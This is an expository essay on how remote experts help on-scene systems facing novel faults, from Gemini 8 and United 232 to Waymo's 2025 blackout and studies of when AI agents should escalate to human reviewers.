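The odds of diversion were also 7.86 times as high when a physician on board volunteered to help (95 per cent confidence interval 4.49 to 13.78). If the chance of diversion were 1 per cent without a physician volunteer, it would be about 7 per cent with one. This association does not show that physicians cause diversions, because crews are more likely to look for a physician when a passenger seems very ill, and very ill passengers are more likely to need a hospital.

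An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10 per cent of patients are seriously ill, and pilots divert for 12 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the others, whether or not a physician helps. Physicians help 80 per cent of the seriously ill patients and 10 per cent of the rest. Pilots then divert for 5.9 per cent of the patients who get a physician's help and 0.8 per cent of those who don't. The odds of diversion are about eight times as high with a physician, even though physicians had no influence on the pilots' decisions.

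Alves and colleagues adjusted for other recorded factors, which should remove some of this effect. But two passengers with the same recorded problem can look very different in person. Physicians may also have a real influence, for example by finding a sign that the cabin crew would miss or by being more cautious about continuing the flight. Separating these explanations would require better measures of how ill each passenger was before the physician arrived.

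### Remote rounds in intensive care

A large randomised trial avoids this problem, though it tested a different kind of advice. TELESCOPE compared 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals. Half continued their usual care, and the other half added video rounds in which a remote specialist discussed the patients with the local team. According to Empendium's *Randomized trial of tele–critical care*, the rounds took place only on weekdays, and the specialist also held monthly meetings about the unit's performance.

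There was a strong case for trying remote rounds in intensive care. Specialists are scarce outside big cities, and no large study had tested whether advising from a distance improves patients' outcomes, according to ISGlobal, a research institute whose staff took part in the study. It included 17,024 patients admitted between June 2019 and April 2021, according to Links Medicus. The remote rounds did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care (HealthDay, *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients*, 2024).

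This is good evidence that regular access to an expert doesn't automatically improve results. The local team has to be able to carry out the advice safely, for example when a specialist recommends taking a patient off a ventilator sooner. Critical Care Reviews notes that many Brazilian public units are short of staff. The trial also overlapped with the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made improvements harder to achieve or detect.

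The TELESCOPE result is weak evidence about calling an expert during a crisis, because its specialists discussed patients at set times and most of those patients did not have a novel problem at that moment. Critical Care Reviews notes that remote intensive care ranges from scheduled advice to continuous monitoring by specialists with authority to act. A specialist who notices a falling blood pressure at 3 a.m. and can order treatment may well have a larger effect than one who offers suggestions on weekdays. Earlier studies of such services were mostly observational, so they can't settle the question.

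### When the experts recommend coming home

Remote advisers cannot supply the equipment or hands that some problems need. On January 7, 2026, NASA announced that an astronaut on the International Space Station had a medical problem. *When Space Missions Become Medical Emergencies* (Howell, 2026) recounts that the agency paused a spacewalk that was only hours away. The astronaut quickly became stable, but the condition was serious enough for NASA to bring the Crew-11 mission home early.

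Zena Cardman, one of the four astronauts, said their training had prepared them well "to get a situation stable". Mission Control and an international group of medical experts worked with the crew on what to do next. Once the patient was stable, they had time to compare treatment in orbit with a return to Earth.

In an earlier case, which NASA revealed in 2020, an astronaut developed a blood clot on the station, and doctors on Earth chose to treat it in space. The astronaut took blood thinners while ultrasound scans tracked the clot. The station did not have enough of the medicine, so the treatment depended on a later cargo delivery. The astronaut finished the mission.

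Without the medical details, outsiders can't judge whether Crew-11 could also have stayed. But the two cases illustrate that before recommending a treatment, an expert needs to know which drugs and instruments are on board, how long they will last, and how soon the patient could reach a hospital. Similarly, an engineer advising a robot needs to know which tools and spare parts it has, because a correct diagnosis is of little use if the only repair requires a part the robot can't get.

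Experts can also recommend a plan that does not depend on finding the cause. Engineers worked on the Starliner's thruster problems for months while the capsule was docked at the station. NASA then flew it back empty and brought its crew home in a different spacecraft. This was slow and inconvenient, but the astronauts' safety no longer depended on the engineers' diagnosis being correct.

### Taking over from an AI agent

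When an AI agent gets stuck, the expert often takes over the whole task instead of advising. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such takeovers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent. The 302 workers with the agent supervised it in standardised chats and handled all other chats themselves.

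A monitoring program alerted the worker when a question exceeded the agent's abilities or when the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared each chat that began with the agent with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start:

| How the chat went | Number of chats | Duration | Customers who came back about the same issue | Rating out of 5 |
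|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert for a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The durations here differ from the published percentages, by a wide margin in two rows. Wang and colleagues report that chats were 41 per cent longer with a frustrated customer and 65 per cent shorter without a takeover. They measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A result of 0.408, for example, means that chats lasted exp(0.408), or 1.50, times as long, an increase of 50 per cent.

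Takeovers worked well after technical alerts but badly after a customer had become frustrated. Takeovers after technical alerts took longer, but these customers were about as satisfied as customers who had dealt with a person throughout, and no more likely to return with the same problem. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat, much later than technical alerts or the workers' own interventions.

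The workers also seemed to put less effort into the late takeovers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert, and were less active in asking for information and offering solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers tried less hard because they thought it was already too late to save the chat.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. The study randomized which workers had the agent, but not which chats went wrong. A chat entered the frustrated group only after the customer had become unhappy, while the matched chats included customers who never did. Some of the unhappy customers might have given anyone a low rating. A worker who takes over late may also have fewer useful questions left to ask, because the agent has already asked several.

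Chats that the agent completed alone received much lower ratings than those handled by people, yet the customers came back no more often. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's style of communication. For workers who also supervised the agent, ratings rose by 0.09 points in the chats they handled entirely by themselves, apparently because they switched away from these chats less often. Across all chats, service became about 3 per cent faster with no significant change in quality.

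The agent is more than two years old, and a current one would presumably need less help. The findings about the people who took over are likely to stay valid longer. They suggest that an expert does better when the system escalates before the customer loses patience or, for a physical fault, before fuel and repair options run out. However, the customer service workers followed standard procedures, so even their technical problems were mostly easier than a novel fault.

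### Using advice safely

An on-scene system should treat the expert's advice as a well-informed hypothesis, because the expert may be missing something only the system can observe. The system can reduce this risk in five steps.

The system starts by restating the advice and the reason for it. Repeating "continue to Hong Kong" confirms only that the pilots heard the words. Adding "because the fault affects only the right engine" lets the engineer question the assumption behind the advice. The reason also helps the system recognise when the advice no longer applies.

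Next, the system asks what would show that the advice is wrong. The expert should be able to name a reading or event that is unlikely if the diagnosis is correct. Apollo 15's test burn was valuable because the result would have been different if the engine had really been receiving a command to fire. If the expert can't name such a reading or event, the system should be wary of any action that is hard to undo.

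The system then agrees with the expert, before it acts, on a stopping condition, which is a measurable limit at which it will abandon the advice, and on what it will do instead. People get used to warnings when no harm follows, so by the third warning they may accept what would have alarmed them at the first. Setting the limit early guards against this.

After acting, the system measures the result rather than only confirming that it sent the command. On Apollo 12, the returning readings showed that the switch had worked, but the crew and controllers had to check separately whether the lightning had damaged the rest of the spacecraft. Some effects take time to appear. Alibaba counted customers who came back within seven days because a chat can end politely without solving the problem.

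Finally, the system reports the result to the expert, even if nothing changed. An expert who hears nothing may assume that the repair worked and use that supposed success as evidence in the next case. A failed repair is also useful because it rules out some causes and may prompt a call to a specialist from another field.

The table applies these steps to the pilots' first call on flight 780. The wording is invented and benefits from hindsight.

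| Step | What the pilots might have said or done |
|---|---|
| Restate the advice | "We will continue to Hong Kong because you think this is a minor fault in the right engine's controls." |
| Ask what would show it wrong | "Would you still think so if the left engine is fluctuating as well?" |
| Set a stopping condition | "If the warning returns or the left engine gets worse, we will plan to land at the nearest suitable airport." |
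| Check the effect | Record both engines' fluctuations every ten minutes and compare them with the first readings. |
| Report back | Send those readings to maintenance control, along with any new warning. |

The choice of stopping condition matters. The left engine gave a warning only during the descent, when the right engine was already failing, so waiting for that warning would have been too late. The right engine's warning had returned about two hours earlier. A rule to divert when that warning returned would have led to some unnecessary diversions on other flights, but on this one it would have given the pilots a chance to land before both engines jammed.

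Checking takes time, so the system also has to decide how much of it to do. Ignoring the possibility that a check rejects good advice, it is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × chance that the check catches a mistake × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose q, the chance that the expert is right, is 90 per cent, a check would catch half the mistakes, and a mistake counts as a loss of 100. The check is then worth doing if it counts as a loss of less than 5 itself. If the action is easy to undo and a mistake counts as a loss of only 10, the limit falls to 0.5. This is why Apollo 12's crew could sensibly throw the switch at once, while the new procedure for Apollo 14 needed hours of simulation.

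When a check is difficult, several safeguards can protect the system even if one fails. In 2001, ammonia leaked from a hose during a spacewalk and froze on astronaut Robert Curbeam's suit. According to Howell, NASA had him stay in sunlight for about half an hour to evaporate the crystals, and his crewmates brushed off the rest. The airlock was then partly refilled with air and vented to remove any remaining ammonia, and the people inside wore oxygen masks for a while, so nobody had to be certain that the sunlight had removed everything.

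Software can carry out some of these steps more reliably than a tired crew. It can record every reading, apply a stopping condition without getting used to an alarm, and report back each time. But the expert must express the advice in terms the software can measure, and the software may follow an instruction it has misunderstood exactly as it would one it has understood. An AI agent should therefore restate the changes it is about to make, including details such as which records it will alter and how it would restore them, and wait for the expert to confirm any it could not reverse.

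Advice is also different from permission, and some people need both, such as paramedics who must phone a doctor before giving certain treatments. A system may find a reason to reject an expert's advice but lack the authority to do anything else, so the expert should say whether a recommendation is also an order.

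## When many systems ask for help at once

An expert's advice is useless if it arrives too late because the expert was busy helping another system. Queueing adds almost nothing to the response time when requests are rare, but it can become the largest part when many systems need help at once. This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city and Waymo's robotaxis sent questions faster than the company's remote assistants could answer them.

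### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

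Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars averaged about two such stops each, so some later reports of 1,500 stalled robotaxis confuse stops with cars. Some stops also had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the dark signals without stopping that long.

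The trouble came from so many stops happening at once. The main events below come from Waymo's filing and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. |
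| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. They are still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
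| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

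Callers to Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and dispatchers also had to queue. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were about 40 per cent above average that day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not quickly end the problem, because the cars already on the road still had to get past dark signals to park or return to a depot.

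### Explanations and criticism

Waymo attributes the delays to a sudden rise in confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests.

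At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had created a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. It had also initially withheld the number of stops (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), but released it three weeks later.

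Problems other than the backlog may have contributed. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cellular network was also down, which Waymo's account does not mention. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also raises the possibility of a network failure, and suggests that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that the company might have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which assistants released them may have mattered.

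Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The city's account suggests there had been warnings. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

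Staffing is the hardest part to judge from outside because Waymo has not said how many assistants were on duty during the blackout. About 70 were on duty in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If all 829 cars in the area had asked for help at once and each request had taken three minutes, 70 assistants would have needed about 35 minutes to answer them, even without handling requests from other cities.

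KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city supervisor objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference and that it could add assistants when demand rose, but it didn't say how many. Its claim about location is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when the wait is many minutes, and a blackout in San Francisco would not cut power in the Philippines. Another supervisor called the company's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Starting in July 2026, a state law required companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

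### Why novel faults come in clusters

A novel fault can affect every copy of a system, because it often comes from a change in the surroundings or a flaw in the design. A worn part, by contrast, usually fails in one car at a time. Copies of the same software will also tend to have low confidence in the same situations. Human taxi drivers at a dark junction might cross, turn round or follow the car in front, but hundreds of identical robotaxis may all stop and ask for help.

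In San Francisco, each car's problem was familiar, but Waymo had not prepared for so many cars requesting help at once. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, so the answer to most of their requests was probably to proceed.

The shared cause can also come from inside the system. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026), and one needed half an hour to reach a customer representative (ForkLog, 2026). AI agents can also fail together. If a company changes the format of a database, every agent that reads it may report the same error within minutes.

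Average demand is a poor guide to how many assistants are needed when many systems request help at once. Suppose a company has 800 cars, and each sends one request a day at a random time. That is about 33 requests an hour, and if each takes three minutes, three or four assistants can answer them promptly. On one day a year, a blackout makes every car send an extra request within the same hour, and answering those within the hour would take 40 assistants. The extra 800 requests raise the annual total of 292,000 by less than 0.3 per cent, so a manager who plans from the annual average would hardly notice them.

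The event that causes many systems to need help may also make help harder to get. Waymo's facilities lost power, and traffic jams slow the crews who retrieve stranded cars. If the network fails, some requests never arrive, so the experts may see fewer requests while the problem gets worse. They should therefore watch for vehicles that stop communicating as well as those that request help.

### How fast a queue grows

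Suppose ten experts each take three minutes to answer a request. Together they can answer 200 an hour. If 400 arrive every hour, 200 are waiting after the first hour, and a request that arrives then waits an hour. This assumes that requests arrive steadily, the queue starts empty, the experts answer in order of arrival and no request is withdrawn.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 100 an hour, the experts can reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour, so clearing it takes two more hours. If requests fall only to 180 an hour, clearing it takes ten hours. In the first case, the 600 requests that arrive during the surge and recovery wait an average of half an hour each.

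If the company could stop all new requests after ten minutes, only about 33 requests would be waiting, and the experts could clear them in another ten minutes. This supports Koopman's argument for suspending the service early, though a real fleet keeps sending requests until its cars are parked.

Long waits can also create more requests. A car waiting in a junction blocks others, which then ask for help, and a dispatcher who gets no answer calls again. If every two requests lead on average to one more, 400 initial requests eventually become 800.

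A queue can be long even when the experts have enough time for all the requests, because requests arrive irregularly. For a single expert, a standard formula gives the average wait before the expert starts on a request:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × average time per request

The load is the share of the time that the expert is busy. With three minutes per request, the results are:

| Load | Average wait |
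|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that the expert takes them in order, and that no system withdraws its request. It also assumes that the time the expert spends on each request follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. The wait depends heavily on how much these times vary. At 90 per cent load, it falls to 13.5 minutes if every request takes exactly three minutes, and rises to 135 minutes if the average is still three minutes but the standard deviation is three times that. Novel faults are likely to be nearer the second case, because one may take a minute to diagnose and the next a day.

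Sharing a queue among experts shortens waits when requests arrive irregularly. If ten experts are each busy 90 per cent of the time, people wait two minutes on average in a shared queue, compared with 27 minutes if each expert has a separate queue. This is a good reason to serve many cities from one pool. But sharing does not help when total demand exceeds what the experts can handle, and it means a blackout in one city can delay cars in all the others.

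### Ways to shorten the wait

The experts can first answer the requests with the shortest time to effect, which is the time left before harm occurs. Suppose three requests arrive together with 20, 10 and 5 minutes left, and each takes three minutes to answer. A single expert who takes them in that order answers the last one after nine minutes, which is too late. In the reverse order, the expert answers all three in time. When there are too many requests to answer in time, however, this rule can waste effort on faults that are already beyond help. The experts should skip those and tell the systems to act alone.

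The ranking also has to account for how serious the harm would be, which the system may be unable to judge. A stopped car can't always detect that the ambulance behind it is carrying a patient. In San Francisco, the people who knew about the patient were on hold in a separate queue. A company should therefore let emergency calls change the order in which its assistants answer the cars.

When many requests have the same cause, one answer may settle them all. Waymo's blackout marking comes close to this, because one piece of information can replace hundreds of confirmations. But one mistake then spreads to the whole fleet. If a general instruction to proceed were unsafe at one junction in 100, cars following it at 7,000 junctions would make about 70 unsafe crossings. Robotaxi companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Markey (2026) notes that a federal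 investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. It is safer to try the instruction on a few cars first and to name the exceptions, such as a junction with firefighters in the road.

Systems also shorten the queue when they withdraw questions they have since answered themselves, as Waymo says its cars usually do. If systems withdrew half of the 400 hourly requests in the example before they reached an expert, ten experts could just keep up. But this works only if the system is allowed to continue without the answer. Waymo says that cars that asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waited until an assistant dealt with the request.

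Requiring systems to be less sure of themselves before they ask reduces demand more directly. The threshold rule already implies this, because a longer queue increases the loss from waiting. Suppose the expert is right 95 per cent of the time, a mistake counts as a loss of 100, asking as a loss of 2 and each minute of waiting as a loss of 1. With a three-minute wait, the system should ask if its own chance of being right is below 90 per cent. That threshold falls to 66 per cent with a 27-minute wait and 33 per cent with an hour's wait.

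The system needs the expected wait to apply this rule, so the experts' software should send it out regularly. A higher bar for asking for help leads to more mistakes, probably at the worst time, because unusual conditions may make every car overconfident in the same way.

Reserve staff avoid that problem but are expensive. Handling 400 requests an hour takes 20 experts, who are busy only a quarter of the time if normal demand is 100 an hour. Keeping 10 on duty and 10 on call costs less, but if those on call need half an hour to start, 100 requests are waiting by then. All 20 experts together can keep the queue from growing but can't shorten it, so each new request waits 15 minutes for as long as the surge lasts. Reserves may also be less skilled than the regular experts, and those who live in the affected city may be unable to get to work.

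Finally, the company can reduce the number of systems at risk before trouble starts. When heavy rain was due on November 18, 2026, Waymo cut its Bay Area fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Companies can rarely take this precaution before a blackout, because blackouts are rarely forecast, and every precautionary withdrawal leaves people without transport.

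### Models of shared attention

These remedies require a way to measure how much each request delays the others. In the example with ten experts, one extra request at the start of the surge takes three minutes of one expert's time, which delays each of the next 600 requests by 18 seconds, or about three hours in total. The system that sends the request has no incentive to account for this delay unless its designers add a penalty for it.

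*When Should AI Agents Ask?* studies how to do this when one person oversees several AI agents. A simple method would give each waiting question a score based on its own task and answer the highest first. The paper proves that no such score is always optimal, using an example with three tasks that each lack one piece of information:

- Task A is urgent, and there is a 75 per cent chance that its agent can find the answer in the records.
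- Task B is less urgent, and the chance is only 10 per cent.
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected total loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to deal with C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can rank them correctly in both.

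Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so the paper proposes an approximation that looks at the tasks in pairs. It calculates the cost of each task if it had a person to itself, then adds a price for every pair that has to share:

price for a pair = cost when they share a person − cost of the first alone − cost of the second alone

For example, suppose only the person can resolve two tasks, and the person is available half the time. If each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on the first task and 1 on the second, the person should answer the first task before the second. The second task then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2 for the pair.

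On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18 to 31 per cent less than three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking, but these are weak baselines. The pairwise method saved only 1.1 per cent on average compared with a policy that planned well for each agent separately.

In another set of simulations, the saving over separate planning grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48. Coordinating agents' questions therefore gains little for someone with a handful of agents but may gain a lot for someone with dozens. The savings came mostly from agents that searched more and asked less, which left the person free to help the others.

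The paper also reports a test of the method with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the method cost an average of 11.2 per cent less than separate planning across ten sets of tasks. The model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4 per cent, but the measured saving varied widely between sets. When searching was expensive and the person was always available, the two methods cost the same.

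Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider a steady stream of tasks instead of a fixed batch. An AI system gives each task a risk score between 0 and 1, then decides it alone or sends it to a team of reviewers. It should send the task if

expected harm of deciding alone ≥ cost of a review + price of congestion

Each task added to the queue increases total future losses, and the increase is larger when the backlog is longer. The system should therefore send only riskier tasks when the reviewers are busy.

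The AI system may also become less reliable for a time, which is instead a reason to send more tasks for review. In the paper's simulation, the expected harm is 50 times the square of the risk score normally and 100 times the square when the system is unreliable. Each review carries a penalty of 2, plus a penalty for congestion. If the congestion penalty is 10, the system should send tasks with a score above 0.49 normally and above 0.35 when it is unreliable. But if unreliability also lengthens the queue and raises the congestion penalty to 22, the threshold returns to 0.49. Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls assumes that the added harm outweighs the added congestion. Designers can't take that assumption for granted in a blackout, which increases both.

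The simulation compared three policies:

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The best policy's cost was 55 per cent lower than the fixed threshold's. But the fixed threshold left the reviewers with almost no queue while the AI system made many severe errors, so a better-chosen one might have done much better. Nearly all of the reduction came from adjusting to the queue, though adjusting to reliability as well cut severe errors by almost half. The paper gives the five reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but at 1.2 tasks a minute each it would be 6. Ten tasks arrived each minute, so they could not have reviewed everything at either rate.

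Neither model fully describes a blackout. Both assume that human answers are always correct, and neither lets one answer settle many requests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats the information missing from each task as independent. Wang and Rachev let every task become riskier at the same time, but the number of arriving tasks does not rise in their model.

Wang and Rachev also prove that, under any policy, if the tasks that are too risky for the AI system to decide alone arrive faster on average than the reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows without end or the system breaks its safety limit. Keeping the average arrival rate below the reviewers' capacity is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the reviewers can handle six such tasks a minute, and two arrive each minute normally but eight when the system is unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. The average is 3.2 a minute,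 well below capacity. An unreliable spell of five minutes adds only about ten tasks to the queue, but one of ten hours adds 1,200, and the reviewers then need another five hours to catch up.

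## Acting before an answer arrives

Some faults do damage before any expert can reply, and for others the experts have nothing useful to add. The on-scene system then has to act on its own judgement, and it needs standing authority to do so, which is permission given in advance to take certain actions without asking. Two crews, one in orbit and one in an airliner, had to act on their own judgement, and ambulance services have decades of experience in deciding how much authority to give.

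### Gemini 8

On March 16, 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 spacecraft with an uncrewed Agena target vehicle, the first docking in orbit. About 27 minutes later the joined vehicles began to roll. The crew had just lost contact with the tracking station in Madagascar, and it was dark outside. The times below are counted from launch and come from NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966).

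| Time since launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00:27 | A short circuit makes Gemini's thruster 8 fire. Scott notices the roll within seconds. |
| 7:00:38 | The crew turns on Gemini's main control thrusters to counter it. |
| 7:02:37 | Thruster 8 stops, and the vehicles stay fairly steady for about five minutes. |
| 7:07:20 | Thruster 8 fires again. |
| 7:15:12 | The crew undocks. Within 17 seconds Gemini is rolling at 30 degrees per second. |
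| 7:15:45 | The control electronics lose power, and the hand controller stops working. |
| 7:16:25 | The crew turns on the separate re-entry thrusters, which do not respond at first. |
| 7:18:16 | The crew cuts the power to the main thrusters, which stops thruster 8. |
| 7:25:30 | Gemini is steady. |

The spin peaked at nearly 300 degrees per second, and the crew began to feel vertigo. They regained control by switching the re-entry thrusters to a mode that did not need the dead electronics.

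The crew first blamed the Agena, which was reasonable because Gemini's own control thrusters were supposedly off and neither man had heard or felt one fire. They shut down the Agena's control system, which had been resisting the roll. The wrong diagnosis did limited harm because they could turn the system back on, and they did so to see whether it helped. NASA recounts that Armstrong saw the propellant for Gemini's main thrusters fall below 30 per cent, a sign that the fault was in his own spacecraft. Undocking confirmed this, but without the Agena's mass Gemini spun much faster.

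The crew had already undocked and turned on the re-entry thrusters when the tracking ship *Coastal Sentry Quebec* picked up their signal. TIME quotes their message as "We've got serious problems here." About halfway through the pass over the ship, they reported that they were slowly regaining control.

Experts could have helped earlier if there had been a link. Nothing in the cockpit showed which thruster was firing, but the spacecraft's recorded telemetry did. An engineer who saw it in the first few minutes might have told the crew to open a single circuit breaker. The crew found the faulty thruster only afterwards, by testing them one at a time. They had to act alone because expert help could not reach them in time. Once Gemini had undocked, even a good link might have been too slow.

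The remedy used re-entry thruster propellant that Gemini needed to stay pointed correctly on the way home. Mission rules required an early return once the crew had activated both sets of re-entry thrusters and used a significant amount of propellant. The crew limited the loss by turning one set off as soon as they knew the thrusters worked. Controllers estimated at the time that two-thirds of the propellant had gone, and a later NASA account gives 75 per cent, but the post-flight calculation in the mission report is about half.

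Gemini 8 splashed down less than 11 hours after launch, on a flight planned for three days. The crew had completed the docking but lost the planned spacewalk and most of the experiments. The mission rule already required an early landing once the re-entry thrusters were used, so nobody had to negotiate that during the spin. Ending the mission early was also clearly better than losing control of the spacecraft.

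### United 232

The crew of United Airlines flight 232 could reach their experts, but the experts had no procedure to give them. On July 19, 1989, a large rotating disk in the DC-10's tail engine broke apart at 37,000 feet. The damage drained all three hydraulic systems, and the pilots had no other way to move the flight controls.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) puts the failure at 3:16 p.m. The aircraft began a descending right turn. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings started to level. From then on, the crew steered with the two remaining engines, using unequal thrust to turn and changing total thrust to raise or lower the nose. The nose kept rising and falling about once a minute, and they never achieved steady flight.

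The crew asked for help almost immediately. They messaged the airline's dispatchers at 3:21, asked for the maintenance centre at 3:25 and were talking to it by 3:27. The centre could offer no instructions the crew did not already have. At about 3:30 the flight engineer told the captain, "he's not telling me anything." The centre contacted the airline's engineers by 3:40, and at 3:45 it reported that the engineers were still assembling. The aircraft hit the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, at 4:00 and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, including one passenger who died a month later.

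A faster reply would probably not have made a safe landing possible. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need a procedure. After the accident, DC-10 pilots tried to land in a simulator without hydraulics. They could control the speed, direction or touchdown point separately, but controlling all three at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that the damaged aircraft could not have landed safely on a runway and that training for the attempt would not have helped. In the threshold rule, q is the expert's chance of being right, and it was close to zero for the question the crew most needed answered.

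The airline did have one suggestion that might have been useful. Its flight operations staff were worried about crosswinds and runway length at Sioux City and wanted the crew to consider Lincoln, Nebraska. The dispatcher passed this on at 3:54, six minutes before the crash, and got no reply. By then the crew were struggling to line up with any runway.

The most useful help came from people closer to the fault. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit at 3:29 and worked the throttles, which freed the pilots for other tasks. An air traffic controller gave them headings and warned them of obstacles. The crew had kept flying the plane while the flight engineer talked to maintenance, so asking for help did not delay their actions.

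### Standing orders for paramedics

Emergencies like these are too rare to show how much authority is best, but paramedics face a smaller version of the same choice every day. Paramedics in many American ambulance services can phone a "base" hospital for orders from a doctor or a specially trained nurse. They also have standing orders, which are written permission to give certain treatments without calling.

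Under Santa Cruz County EMS Agency's *Guidelines for Medical Control Orders* (2018), most treatments need no call, some need a call "if possible", and a few need a doctor's order. The middle category suits an unreliable link, because the paramedic must try to call but can still treat the patient if nobody answers. OCEMS's *ALS Base Contact* (2026), a policy for Orange County, California, also authorises some procedures before a call. It encourages paramedics to call whenever they see a benefit, so permission to act does not discourage them from asking.

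Estimates differ on how much time calls add. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, published in 2020, cites earlier research that a call takes about four minutes of a doctor's time and keeps the ambulance at the scene longer. But *Effect of standing orders on paramedic scene time for trauma patients* found that standing orders made almost no difference to time at the scene. The average was 15.3 minutes for 87 unstable patients before the service introduced standing orders, and 15.1 minutes for 110 patients afterwards. The study had a 92 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two minutes. Another comparison found that standing orders saved about five minutes. One possible explanation is that a call adds little time when one paramedic can phone while another treats the patient.

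Consultations that convey more information, such as those by video, may take longer. In *Video support for prehospital stroke consultation*, a 2024 simulation study, the median time at the scene rose from about 16 to 22 minutes when crews consulted by video. Only four crews used video, and none had used it before, so practice might reduce the difference.

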